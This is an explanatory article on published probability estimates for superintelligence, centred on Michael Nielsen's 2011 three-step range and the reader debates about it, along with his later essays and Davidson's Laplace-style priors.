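# Estimating the probability of superintelligence: published bounds from scientists and the reasoning behind them

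## What is being estimated, and what a bound on a probability means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Since the 1960s, scientists, philosophers and forecasters have published estimates of the chance that people will build such a machine. Some gave a single figure or a phrase such as "more probable than not". Others gave a lower and an upper bound. The physicist Michael Nielsen, for example, gave a range of 0.2 percent to just over 70 percent. Much of the spread in these estimates comes from disagreement about the prospects of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of it comes from wording, because the authors have different events in mind, allow different amounts of time, and mean different things by a bound.

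### The events

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), describing an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must far surpass the cleverest person at each activity, so one that beat most people at most things would not qualify.

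The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a similar bar in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which required an intellect that far outperforms the most gifted people in almost every field. He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do badly at many ordinary tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. The wording at the head of this section comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom also mentioned "weak superintelligence", a mind that has about the same abilities as a human brain but runs much faster. A definition that includes weak superintelligence should get a probability at least as high as one that requires better thinking as well as faster thinking.

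Human-level AI is a machine at least as capable as a typical person across most intellectual work, which is an earlier and easier target than superintelligence. Surveys of researchers usually ask about a version of it called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined by performance at human professions or tasks. Some forecasters prefer to ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system need not be superintelligent.

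I. J. Good wrote that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, it seemed "fairly probable" that they could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. Bostrom expected superintelligence to become feasible soon after human-level AI. The two events need separate probabilities because a reader can accept that human-level AI is likely and still reject both claims.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion. Bostrom pointed out that if software stopped improving after human-level AI but processors kept doubling in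 speed every eighteen months, a few doublings would be enough for weak superintelligence. Conversely, a burst of self-improvement could run into diminishing returns and stop short of superintelligence.

The science fiction author Vernor Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the transformation of the world that follows the creation of superintelligence. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* restates Vinge's 1993 essay as three events. Event A is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within, say, 100 years. Event B is that those computers can rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon become far more intelligent than people. Event C is that this enormously transforms the world.

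Event B combines superintelligence with a fast, self-driven route to it. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive slowly, through decades of human engineering, should give B a low probability even while giving superintelligence a high one. Event C might not happen even if B does. Nielsen had met sceptics who thought such machines might take no interest in people, or that faster theoretical discovery would not change much because the main bottlenecks in civilisation are elsewhere. One of his readers made the opposite point, that software minds could change the world a great deal without exceeding human intelligence in quality, because their owners could copy them and speed them up at will.

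People have since used the word "singularity" more loosely in public. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way and was part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. By Vinge's definition, it could be under way only if superintelligence already existed.

### Credences and the chain rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. In *Is it meaningful to talk about a probability of 65.7%*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2012) argued that a probability can mean a lot even for an event that will never recur, since people have to make decisions whose results depend on it. He was answering a critic who objected to such probabilities for presidential elections, contrasting them with balls drawn at random from an urn. Some people make the same objection about superintelligence, because nobody can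 rerun the century to count how often it appears by a given date. Gelman did see a limit to useful precision. He thought "60%" was fine, "65%" was a maybe, and further digits meant nothing beyond some point.

A single outcome seldom shows whether a probability estimate was reasonable. Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but a forecaster who gives each of 100 events a 55 percent probability should expect about 45 of them not to happen. An observer can check calibration, the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often such events happen, but only across many forecasts. For superintelligence, there are no past cases to consult. In the paper that made this prediction, Good also listed estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred among the main difficulties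 of information retrieval, and called the available theories "very incomplete".

Many authors respond by breaking the event into steps. They estimate each step as a conditional probability, written P(B|A), which is the probability of B on the assumption that A happens. An everyday case shows how the steps combine. A woman applies for a job in another city. Let A be that the firm interviews her, B that it offers her the job, and C that she moves to the city to take it. She puts the chance of an interview at 0.5, the chance of an offer after an interview at 0.4, and the chance of moving after an offer at 0.9. Then

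P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) × P(A) = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A). If B cannot happen without A, then "A and B" is the same event as B, so P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A). Likewise, if C cannot happen without B, then P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B), and substituting the first equation into the second gives the product. When pressed by a reader, Nielsen stated the requirement in terms of sets, with C inside B and B inside A. If the events do not nest this way, the formula does not hold in general.

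The applicant's overall chance of an offer, before she knows whether she has an interview, is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If she mistakenly used 0.2 in place of 0.4, she would count the risk of no interview twice and get 0.09. She might also split the offer into two steps, in which the interviewers like her and then the director approves the post. The conditional probabilities of these steps must still multiply to 0.4, so if they were equal, each would be about 0.63. Splitting an event into more steps doesn't make it less probable, so if her answer falls when she adds a step, either the new figures are too low or the old one was too high.

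A chain estimate assumes that every step is necessary, so it is too low if the result can come about another way. If the firm sometimes hires temporary staff permanently without an interview, the product covers only the interview route and the true figure is higher. Muehlhauser (2012) counted an intelligence explosion among the outcomes that could happen in any of several ways, and noted that people tend to underestimate how likely such outcomes are.

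### Three meanings of "bound"

Nielsen's range covers the credences that different reasonable people could hold, rather than one person's belief. He asked what a careful sceptic and a careful enthusiast might each defend, given how little anyone understood about brains and machine intelligence, and he treated more extreme figures as overconfident. Anyone who disputes the range has to argue about which credences are reasonable. For example, they could defend a very low figure by offering the deep insight into human thought that Nielsen thinks it would require.

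A range can also describe one person's uncertainty about their own figure. Commenters on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, have argued over whether this makes sense. In *Open thread October 2011* (2011), a poster put the probability that a working and growing superintelligence already existed at between one in a million and one in a thousand, and claimed at least 50 percent confidence in that interval. Another commenter objected that a probability already expresses uncertainty, so an interval around it adds nothing intelligible. In a later LessWrong discussion, *Error margins*, a participant illustrated the objection with a friend, Jamie, who is at the club with probability 0.8. Jamie is either there or somewhere else, the participant argued, so there is no "real probability" that the 0.8 could differ from, and nothing for an error margin to measure.

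One defender of the interval compared the estimate to a difficult calculation about drawing cards from a deck under strange rules, where a person might get an answer of 1/5 but be only 50 percent confident of having calculated it correctly. Another commenter agreed with the objectors that the poster's statement made no sense, but still wanted some way to give a probability and say how sure one is of it. This commenter imagined two bags, one holding a million ordinary coins and the other holding 500,000 coins with two heads and 500,000 with two tails. A coin drawn from either bag has a one-half chance of coming up heads on the first toss, yet the two situations seem different. The commenter did not know how to formalise the difference, but the estimate of one half is more stable for the first bag. After one head, an ordinary coin still has an even chance of heads, while a coin from the second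 bag is certain to come up heads again.

Arithmetic also supported the sceptics. Suppose the poster's interval is the middle half of a distribution of possible values. A quarter of the weight then lies above the top of the interval, one in a thousand. If that quarter sat at 1 percent, it would contribute 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 to the average, which is already more than one in a thousand. (The commenter who raised this wrote 0.004, which is too high, but the conclusion still holds.) Anyone who has to bet today needs the average, and an interval that leaves out the upper tail can badly mislead them about it.

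Both sides seem to be right about different uses. A spread of values reduces to one number for an immediate bet, but it matters a good deal when deciding whether to gather more evidence or how far to revise the estimate when news arrives. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) proposed reporting both the estimate and its firmness. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 should give 0.37 and add how far they would expect it to move after, say, another hour of thought. Rounding the guess to "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" loses information without telling the listener how firm the guess is.

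Figures can still look more authoritative than they are. Another commenter in the 2011 thread complained that people trust a conclusion more when it contains mathematics, and cited the one-in-a-million estimate as an example. Someone replied that the poster had used numbers to state a view, not to justify it. That seems a fair defence, but it also means that readers have to look elsewhere for the reasons behind the estimate.

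The remaining kind of bound follows from logic. If one event cannot happen without another, it cannot be more probable than the other. A person who gives a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe caused by superintelligence before 2100 must give at least 10 percent to superintelligence before 2100. A person who gives human-level AI a 30 percent chance within a century cannot give more than 30 percent to Nielsen's event C over the same century. Such a bound applies only to someone who holds the first estimate, and any error in that estimate carries over to the bound. The definitions and dates must also match exactly. If the 10 percent includes disasters caused by AI systems with less than superhuman ability, it sets no lower bound on the probability of superintelligence.

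### Horizon and conditions

The horizon of an estimate is the date by which the event must happen for the estimate to count as right. Good's horizon was the end of the twentieth century, and Nielsen's was 100 years. Bostrom outlined "the case for" superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant only to present a case, not to make a prediction, and put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

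The same belief produces very different probabilities over different periods. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a constant 1 percent chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived would put the probability at about 10 percent over 10 years, 22 percent over 25 years, and 63 percent over a century. Two authors who publish 10 percent and 63 percent might therefore agree, if their figures cover different periods.

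Longer horizons leave more time for superintelligence to arrive, but they also give any estimate a weaker basis. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the argument that a development is likely because nobody has shown why it could not happen. He thought this argument grew weaker the further ahead one looked, and asked whether there was any pre-1950 forecast about the twenty-first century that didn't now seem mostly quaint.

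Few questions about superintelligence have a threshold as clear as the one in a survey question about the H5N1 influenza virus in *Communicating Uncertainty*. Respondents estimated the probability that the virus would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter "some time during the next 3 years". The question defined "efficient" as able to spread through at least two epidemiological generations of people, so an observer could have checked the answers three years later.

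Estimates also differ in what they assume. Nielsen meant his figures to be unconditional, so he counted a major regression of civilisation as a way for A, B or C to fail. He thought it hard to deny that such a regression had at least a few percent chance of happening within the century. One of his readers was willing to give human-level AI 99 percent, but only if the destruction of civilisation was excluded. Comparing the two figures requires first adjusting one of them for this difference.

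A deliberate halt matters in the same way. Bostrom thought strong political forces might oppose development once AI approached human level, but he expected it to continue anyway because of profit, curiosity, ideology or the lack of an enforceable ban. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, and in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a US bill to halt such work until the government had set up a department to oversee it.

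Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by some date a 60 percent chance if neither war nor a ban interferes, and a 10 percent chance if one does. If the forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that neither will interfere, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. If the forecaster later lowers that 80 percent to 60, the overall probability falls to 0.40, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

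## Michael Nielsen's range of 0.2 to 70 percent

Michael Nielsen published *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* on his blog in January 2011. According to his website, *Michael Nielsen's notebook*, he has worked on quantum computing, open science and AI, and his current work includes existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival.

Intelligent people had told Nielsen they were utterly certain that the Singularity was "complete tosh", while others were similarly certain that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. He mainly wanted to know whether the dismissal could be justified. When a reader complained that it was far too early to attach probabilities to the idea, he replied that people who call it nonsense are already asserting a very low probability.

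Nielsen's calculation uses three events he took from Vinge: human-level computers (A), their rapid self-improvement (B) and the transformation of the world (C). His horizon is 100 years, so all three have to happen before 2111. If the first human-level machine appeared in 2105, B would have only six years to happen. An estimate of P(B|A) therefore has to account for the chance that A happens too late for B to follow in time, as well as the chance that self-improvement never works.

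Nielsen chose two probability ranges for each step. The wide one runs from a reasonable sceptic's estimate to a reasonable enthusiast's, and the narrower one is for people with more moderate views. The table gives both ranges, with the products for B and C.

| | Lowest | Moderate low | Moderate high | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: human-level AI | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B, given A: rapid self-improvement | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
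| C, given B: transformed world | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product for B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Product for C | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.512 | 0.729 |

At the low end, the probability of C is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500. At the high end it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which Nielsen reported as just over 70 percent. He rounded the moderate range to "1 to 50 percent". He regarded both ends of the wider range as extreme, and found the lower one especially striking because even someone who took the most sceptical view he thought defensible at every step would get a figure "still edging into the realm of a serious possibility".

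### Why he excluded more extreme figures

Nielsen argued that anyone who gives a very high or very low probability is implicitly claiming knowledge. Someone who gives an event a 1 percent chance implies that they understand quite a bit about why it won't happen. If they don't understand that, they are probably overconfident.

He supported this with psychological research on overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, as he described it, people estimated the probability that they could spell a word correctly. When they said they were 100 percent certain, they were right only 80 percent of the time. A reader asked whether the subjects had faced a proper scoring rule, a system of penalties under which people do best by reporting their true beliefs. Without one, they might have had other reasons to claim certainty. Nielsen remembered reading about an experiment that involved gambling, but he didn't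 remember the details.

The spelling result supports Nielsen's general warning, but it doesn't determine his limits. Someone who took it literally would replace certainty with 80 percent, which would give limits of 0.2 and 0.8. These match his moderate limits for A and for P(B|A), although he didn't derive them this way. People who learn that they are overconfident about spelling can adjust towards their actual success rate, but nobody has a success rate for predicting superintelligence. The research therefore gives a reason to doubt a claim of 1 or 99 percent without supplying a better figure.

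Nielsen could imagine a sceptic choosing a probability of 0.2 for human-level AI, but he would have had a hard time taking 0.01 seriously, because an estimate that low would require an insight into human thought that he believed nobody yet had. He mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose, who had speculated that intelligence and consciousness may require effects from quantum mechanics or quantum gravity. Nielsen believed Penrose would admit that his reasoning was quite speculative, and that most people who argue against the possibility of human-level AI would also admit to being unsure of some of their steps.

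Those doubts matter even for someone who is 80 percent sure that an argument like Penrose's rules out human-level AI. Suppose they give human-level AI an even chance if the argument is wrong. Their probability for A is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is Nielsen's lower limit. To get down to 0.01, they would have to be 98 percent sure of the argument.

Nielsen objected to 0.99 for much the same reason. Human-level AI might need only a continuation of existing work, but it might also depend on some unknown physical effect that was extraordinarily hard to engineer. He thought this unlikely but couldn't exclude it. The chance that civilisation would collapse also counted against 0.99, since nearly all civilisations in history had lasted no more than a few centuries. He told one reader that he had calculated this chance in various ways while choosing his range for A. He had also considered that a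 collapse might happen after A but before B or C.

For self-improvement, he thought that assigning a probability much above 0.9 meant ignoring the possibility of an unknown bottleneck, while assigning one much below 0.1 required a deep insight into why the process was impossible. One reader argued that B was like a perpetual motion machine, because if a computer could build another even minutely more intelligent than itself, the process would never end and would lead to infinite intelligence. But an endless process need not lead to infinite intelligence, because the gains could shrink. If each new machine brought half as large an improvement as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain. That limit could still be far above human intelligence, which is all B requires.

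Another reader argued that technology could not keep developing exponentially on Earth because its energy use would overheat the planet. He estimated that using 100 times as much energy as people did then would by itself warm the Earth by 1 °C, and that using 1,000 times as much would warm it by a catastrophic 10 °C. Someone else pointed out that a computer in 1970 might have executed 10 million instructions a second on 100 kilowatts, whereas one in 2011 could execute 10 billion on 100 watts, which is a million times as many instructions for the same energy. An energy limit would therefore restrict machine intelligence only if such gains ran out early. Neither the energy limit nor the perpetual motion argument justifies a figure much below 0.1.

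The range for P(C|B), 0.2 to 0.9, has the least support, since Nielsen gave no reasons for it in the essay. An anonymous commenter suggested raising the lower limit to 0.5, arguing that machines able to find a cure for cancer or work out economical fusion power would surely change the world. Nielsen found the argument very plausible and said he had been tempted to use a higher limit, but had wanted to be conservative. The change would raise the lowest figure for C from 0.2 percent to 0.5 percent.

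### The range for superintelligence itself

The thread *[Reference request] Article by scientist giving lower and upper bounds* shows that people can easily misremember what such a range covers. A LessWrong user was looking for an article that put bounds on "the probability of superintelligence" using a three-part Fermi calculation, a rough estimate built from several guessed quantities. Another user posted a link and described Nielsen's three steps, and the first user confirmed that this was the article.

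Nielsen's range of 0.2 to 70 percent is for the probability that the world is transformed. In his chain, superintelligence arrives with event B, so its probability is P(B|A) × P(A). This ranges from 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). His moderate limits give 4 to 64 percent.

A later remark by Nielsen brings the two ranges closer together. He had originally described the transformed world as "utterly unrecognizable". One reader objected that the continents would still be there. Another said the world had already changed that much for his mother, who couldn't use a computer or really understand what her children did. Nielsen replied that he regretted the phrase, and that C was about humans losing their place as the most intelligent race on Earth. On that definition, P(C|B) should be close to 1, because humans lose that place once computers far more intelligent than people exist.

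Nielsen reported reasons for scepticism about C elsewhere in the comments, but they don't apply to the new definition. Machines could ignore people completely, or fail to remove the main bottlenecks in civilisation, and still be more intelligent than anyone alive. With P(C|B) near 1, the range for C would also be about 1 to 81 percent, but Nielsen didn't change the published figures.

The range for B is still too low as an estimate for superintelligence if you think it could arrive without rapid self-improvement. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a probability of 0.5. If it is built, they think there is a 0.1 chance that it rapidly improves itself and a separate 0.4 chance that human engineers slowly develop it into superintelligence within the 100 years. Their probability for B is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, but their probability for superintelligence is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.25.

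### What lies between the endpoints

Reaching either end of Nielsen's range requires an extreme estimate at every step. A sceptic who gives 0.1 to A and 0.1 to P(B|A), but accepts that superintelligence would very probably transform the world, gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, or 0.9 percent, which is more than four times the minimum. An enthusiast who gives 0.5 to self-improvement and 0.9 to the other two steps gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 41 percent.

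The point halfway between 0.2 and 72.9 percent is about 37 percent, but multiplying the middle figures for each step (0.5, 0.5 and 0.55) gives only about 14 percent. The geometric midpoint is lower still, at about 4 percent, which is roughly 19 times the minimum and one nineteenth of the maximum.

If many people each picked a number at random for each step, with all numbers in the step's range equally likely and all picks independent, the products of their picks would average about 14 percent. About 97 percent of the products would fall inside the moderate range of 1.2 to 51.2 percent. For superintelligence alone, the average is 25 percent and the geometric midpoint of the range is 9 percent.

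People are unlikely to choose the three figures independently, because someone who is optimistic about human-level AI is probably also more optimistic than average about what would follow. If each person chose figures equally far along all three ranges, the average for C would rise from 14 to about 21 percent. Nielsen didn't offer any of these figures as a best estimate, and he stressed that he was not calculating his own opinion.

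Multiplying the probabilities also lets sceptics be more certain than enthusiasts. Under Nielsen's limits, a reasonable person can be 99.8 percent sure that C won't happen, but at most 72.9 percent sure that it will. The lower bound of 0.2 percent is odd, given that Nielsen refused to take a 1 percent estimate of A seriously. If he had applied limits of 0.1 and 0.9 directly to C, he would have ruled out 0.2 percent as overconfident.

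### Whether more steps lower the answer

The first comment on the essay accused Nielsen of thinking that all reasonable probabilities lie between 1/5 and 4/5. If so, multiplying the probabilities of any three steps would give a result between (1/5)³ and (4/5)³, or about 0.8 to 51 percent. Nielsen answered that he had made no such general claim and could easily find events to which he would assign probabilities outside that range.

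An anonymous commenter developed the objection by adding a step between B and C, that the machines "will care at all about humanity and the physical world". The commenter thought this step would lower the top of the range because its probability is below 100 percent. Nielsen replied that the two new conditional probabilities would have to multiply to the old P(C|B), so the range would not change.

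The commenter accepted the mathematics but said it missed the problem. By Nielsen's own approach, each of the new steps would get its own range of 0.2 to 0.9, and their product would run from 0.04 to 0.81, so the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to count. The commenter also worked backwards from the result. If A has a probability of at least 0.1 and consists of three equally likely steps, each step must have a probability of at least 0.46, so a lower limit of 0.1 can't be right for all of them.

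Nielsen and the commenter misunderstood each other in part of the exchange that followed. Nielsen returned to the equation, and at one point concluded that the commenter didn't accept the standard formulation of probability theory. The commenter did accept it, but disputed the numbers Nielsen had put into the equation.

Nielsen's better reply was to examine what a longer chain would imply. Suppose a sceptic agrees that people may build human-level machines, but adds four further conditions before the machines can operate freely, each with a probability of 0.5. The probability of meeting all four is 1/16, so the sceptic is claiming that if people build such machines, there is a more than 93 percent chance that they will keep them locked away. Nielsen called this "absurdly high", since virtually no significant technology had stayed locked away for long. The closest example he knew was the encryption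 method RSA, and intelligence agencies had shared even that among themselves. He concluded that the sceptic must have been wrong to give each condition only 0.5.

The commenter cited nuclear weapons and high-precision GPS as technologies that governments had managed to restrict, and then proposed a longer chain:

- No catastrophe destroys too much of the industrial base.
- Someone invents a software design capable of human-level intelligence.
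- Someone builds hardware powerful enough to run it.
- Someone with access to both has the permission and motivation to combine them.
- Legal restrictions don't prevent the AI from rewriting itself.
- Its owners let it run long enough to develop.
- It discovers, or learns from people, a way to increase its own intelligence.
- It uses this method on a large enough scale.
- It then transforms the world.

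The commenter thought a sceptic could defend 0.1 to 0.2 for the fourth step, because the ancient Greeks built a steam engine without finding a good use for it. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9 on all nine steps, the range would run from one in a billion to 39 percent.

Nielsen objected to the sceptical figures for the steps between the software design and the long run, which implied that even if someone knew how to design a working AI, there was a 99 percent chance that nobody would implement it. He didn't believe any reasonable person could argue for such odds. He also warned against treating helpful conditions as necessary ones, since human-level AI could still arrive after a nuclear war or the end of Moore's law, the trend towards denser and cheaper computer chips. While preparing the essay, he had tried similar breakdowns of A and couldn't get far below 0.1 without "a real stretch". But he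 hadn't spent much time on it, and conceded that a more thoughtful model might go well below that.

Nielsen's reply is also an objection to estimates that use longer chains of steps. If the figures for a set of small steps imply an absurd figure for the larger step they make up, the figures for the small steps are wrong. Later critics called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

But the same check applies to Nielsen's own three steps. At his lowest figures, P(C|A) is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so he allows a reasonable sceptic to be 98 percent sure that human-level AI would not lead to a transformed world. The commenter complained that if Nielsen could get low odds by judging steps separately, other people could do the same with theirs. The best defence is that people have a long record of using the technologies they invent, whereas no machine has ever redesigned itself to superhuman intelligence,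 so more scepticism is reasonable about self-redesign. This is a good defence, but it means that the limits for each step have to come from what people know about that step, and that ignorance alone can't justify the same standard limits for all of them.

### Ignorance and unsupported claims

Two readers thought that ignorance should make the range far wider. One, who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggested that after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the real range might be 0.0001 to 99 percent, or "maybe it will happen, maybe it won't". The same reader then called the probability of it happening within 20 years "high". The other argued that less knowledge always means a larger range, and proposed a lower limit for A of one in a billion and an upper limit just as close to certainty. Nielsen didn't reply to either.

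They confuse what might be true with what a person should believe. If a bag holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion, the share of red could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Yet someone about to draw a ball, with no reason to think red is rare, would be foolish to give red a probability of one in a billion. Someone who did would turn down a bet on red even at odds of a million to one. Ignorance of this kind moves a sensible credence away from 0 and 1, as Nielsen assumed.

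Nielsen doesn't explain why the lower limit should be 0.1 instead of 0.05 or 0.01, however, and the bottom of the range depends heavily on that choice. If the lower limit for A, the probability of human-level AI, is 0.01 and his limits for self-improvement stay the same, the lowest figure for superintelligence falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Raising the upper limit for A from 0.9 to 0.99 only increases the highest figure from 81 to 89 percent.

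A reader from "the 'singularity is tosh' camp" worried instead that if lack of knowledge is enough to justify giving a claim a respectable probability, people could defend all sorts of "tea-cups in the sky" the same way. The reader was alluding to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's argument that nobody has to believe in a teapot orbiting the Sun merely because nobody can disprove it.

Nielsen took the example literally. Astronauts may carry some personal items, so a teacup could have orbited the Earth. He thought this very unlikely, but not a one-in-a-million event. He considered a teapot orbiting Saturn far less likely, because it would have had to travel on one of the very few missions there, and their designers worked to tight weight limits. Engineers would have noticed it before launch, or afterwards when the spacecraft adjusted its orientation. He said he would rather buy a lottery ticket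 than bet on the teapot near Saturn. The reader came away somewhat less dismissive of the Singularity.

The reply shows that Nielsen's approach doesn't give every claim a substantial probability, because background knowledge can justify a very low one. It is less helpful for claims people have no such knowledge about. Many of these deserve a low probability because they are specific. For example, someone who knows only that a lottery sold a million tickets should give any one ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

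Nielsen needs a positive reason to treat human-level AI differently and keep it in the middle of the scale. Human brains provide a fairly good one, because they show that a physical system can have human intelligence, and engineers may find a way to build another. Event B has no comparable precedent, so his limits of 0.1 and 0.9 are easier to defend for the first step than for the second, although he used the same numbers for both.

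Another reader questioned whether people can make consistent estimates in stages. The reader bet that if you asked someone for the probability of an event, and then for the conditional probabilities of the steps leading to it, the product of those probabilities wouldn't match the direct answer. People also struggle to tell very small probabilities apart. More steps might help if their errors were random, but if the errors are all in the same direction, each step adds to the total error. The reader therefore recommended asking for the final probability directly.

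Nielsen didn't answer this comment either. The concern about accumulating errors is sound. If someone sets each of three factors 20 percent too low, their product will be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 of the correct value, or about half. But the reader gave no evidence that direct answers are more accurate. The direct answers Nielsen had heard included complete dismissal and complete conviction, so they could hardly all be right. Comparing a direct answer with a calculated one is still useful, because a disagreement shows that at least one of them needs to change.

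Someone else doubted that experts could predict anything 50 to 100 years ahead, and mentioned a test in which experts had done barely better than chance at predicting the world a decade later. Nielsen supposed that the test was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's, and answered that his own essay made no concrete predictions. This is true but a little evasive, because he was ruling out certain predictions as unreasonable. He could have said that poor forecasting records support his argument, since they are a reason to distrust anyone who claims 99 percent confidence about the next century.

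He also did not answer a complaint that nobody had a scientific definition of intelligence, or any way to measure it beyond the range of human performance. Two people could both give B a probability of 0.3 and have different machines in mind. This makes the exact endpoints less meaningful, though the problem affects people who dismiss the Singularity just as much.

### Nielsen's later essays

In the comments, a reader took Nielsen's moderate range of 1 to 50 percent for the Singularity and guessed that a Singularity would have a 1 to 50 percent chance of wiping out most life on Earth. Multiplying the two ranges gave a 0.01 to 25 percent chance that both would happen.

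People often call an estimate of this kind a "probability of doom". In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen called the concept "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on choices people can still make. He was frustrated to hear employees of AI companies use it as though their own decisions had no effect. He also called it a "conceptual hazard", an idea that can lead people into mistakes just by being used, and thought it served mainly as marketing.

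Nielsen had the same objection to asking how long it will take to build superintelligence, and wrote in a footnote that such questions make sense only with stated assumptions about human behaviour. He thought superintelligence was plausibly a few years to a few decades away, assuming no major change of attitude among the people running the technology, no especially restrictive policies and no major war or other disaster. In the main text, he said people were likely to build it within three decades, and perhaps much sooner, unless there was a disaster or a major effort to slow down.

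In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) made a similar "weakly-held guess" that, without strong action or a disaster, superintelligence was most likely one to three decades away, with a considerable chance of it coming sooner or later. He also expected a transition to a posthuman world in the twenty-first century, barring a dramatic slowdown. But he wrote that timelines are "something we are collectively deciding".

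These statements are hard to compare with the 2011 range. That range covered what other reasonable people might think and allowed for every way the event could fail to happen, whereas the later statements are Nielsen's own opinions and exclude disasters and deliberate slowdowns. They also refer to a different event. By 2024, Nielsen was defining superintelligence as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks, however people build it. This definition is clearer than event B, and it is easier to satisfy because it doesn't require machines to have improved themselves. His remarks suggest that he had moved towards the enthusiast's end of the range on whether superintelligence is coming, although he gave no probability.

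Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, avoided the question of whether people will achieve artificial superintelligence (ASI) by assuming that they already had. He acknowledged that ASI might be many decades away, but said that his fundamental concerns would be the same if it eventually arrived. He wanted to explain why well-informed people disagree so strongly about the danger. He thought that they differ in how much it takes to convince them and in how comfortable they are with arguments based on highly simplified models.

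He compared this with early research on climate change, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they believed different toy models. Scientists didn't begin to develop satisfactory models until the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thought the study of superintelligence was still at the toy-model stage. He described a long email exchange with an acquaintance whose intuitions about dangerous technology were the opposite of his, and said that neither of them could prove their suspicions. He had argued similarly in 2011 that nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify an extreme probability.

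In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen again gave no probability for superintelligence, and said he was not implying anything about whether current language models were close to it. But he thought it "very likely" that superintelligence would discover "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, cheap technologies that could end humanity.

In the same essay, Nielsen argued against treating technological progress as inevitable. The number of possible technologies grows exponentially as people build on earlier ones, so almost all will never exist, however long people explore. He concluded that people's ideas and institutions affect which technologies they develop. The argument is convincing for obscure inventions but weaker for superintelligence, which several wealthy companies are trying to build. In 2023 Nielsen had observed that "enormous systems" were starting to push for it.

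Nielsen's objection to probabilities is strongest when the forecaster can influence the result. If the head of an AI company gives a 70 percent chance of superintelligence by some date, part of that figure is a forecast of the company's own decisions. An outsider with little influence can reasonably assign probabilities to what companies and governments will choose, just as a voter can to the result of an election. Both the executive and the outsider could meet Nielsen's objection by giving separate probabilities for different policies, such as one if development continues unrestricted and another if governments agree to halt it.

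## Estimates of the first step: the chance of human-level AI

Nielsen put the probability of human-level AI within a century between 0.1 and 0.9 because he thought it would be overconfident to give a more extreme figure. Other authors have tried to calculate the probability. Some start from how long ambitious research projects usually take and how long people have already been working on AI. Others estimate how much computation it would take to match the human brain and when anyone could afford it.

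### Laplace's rule of succession

In 2021 Tom Davidson wrote a report on "semi-informative priors" for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on the risks of AI. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a particular body of evidence. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person heard only how many researchers and how much computing power the field had, and that nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson's central estimate was that this person should give AGI an 8 percent chance of being built by the end of 2036. Other inputs that he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent.

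He used "AGI" to mean software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is harder to achieve than human-level AI, which only has to match a typical person. Anyone who accepts one of his figures should therefore give human-level AI at least the same probability over the same period.

Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the sunrise. Laplace considered an observer who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assumed that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any sunrise was observed. The probability of a sunrise the next day is then (N + 1) / (N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise if two imaginary days are added to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

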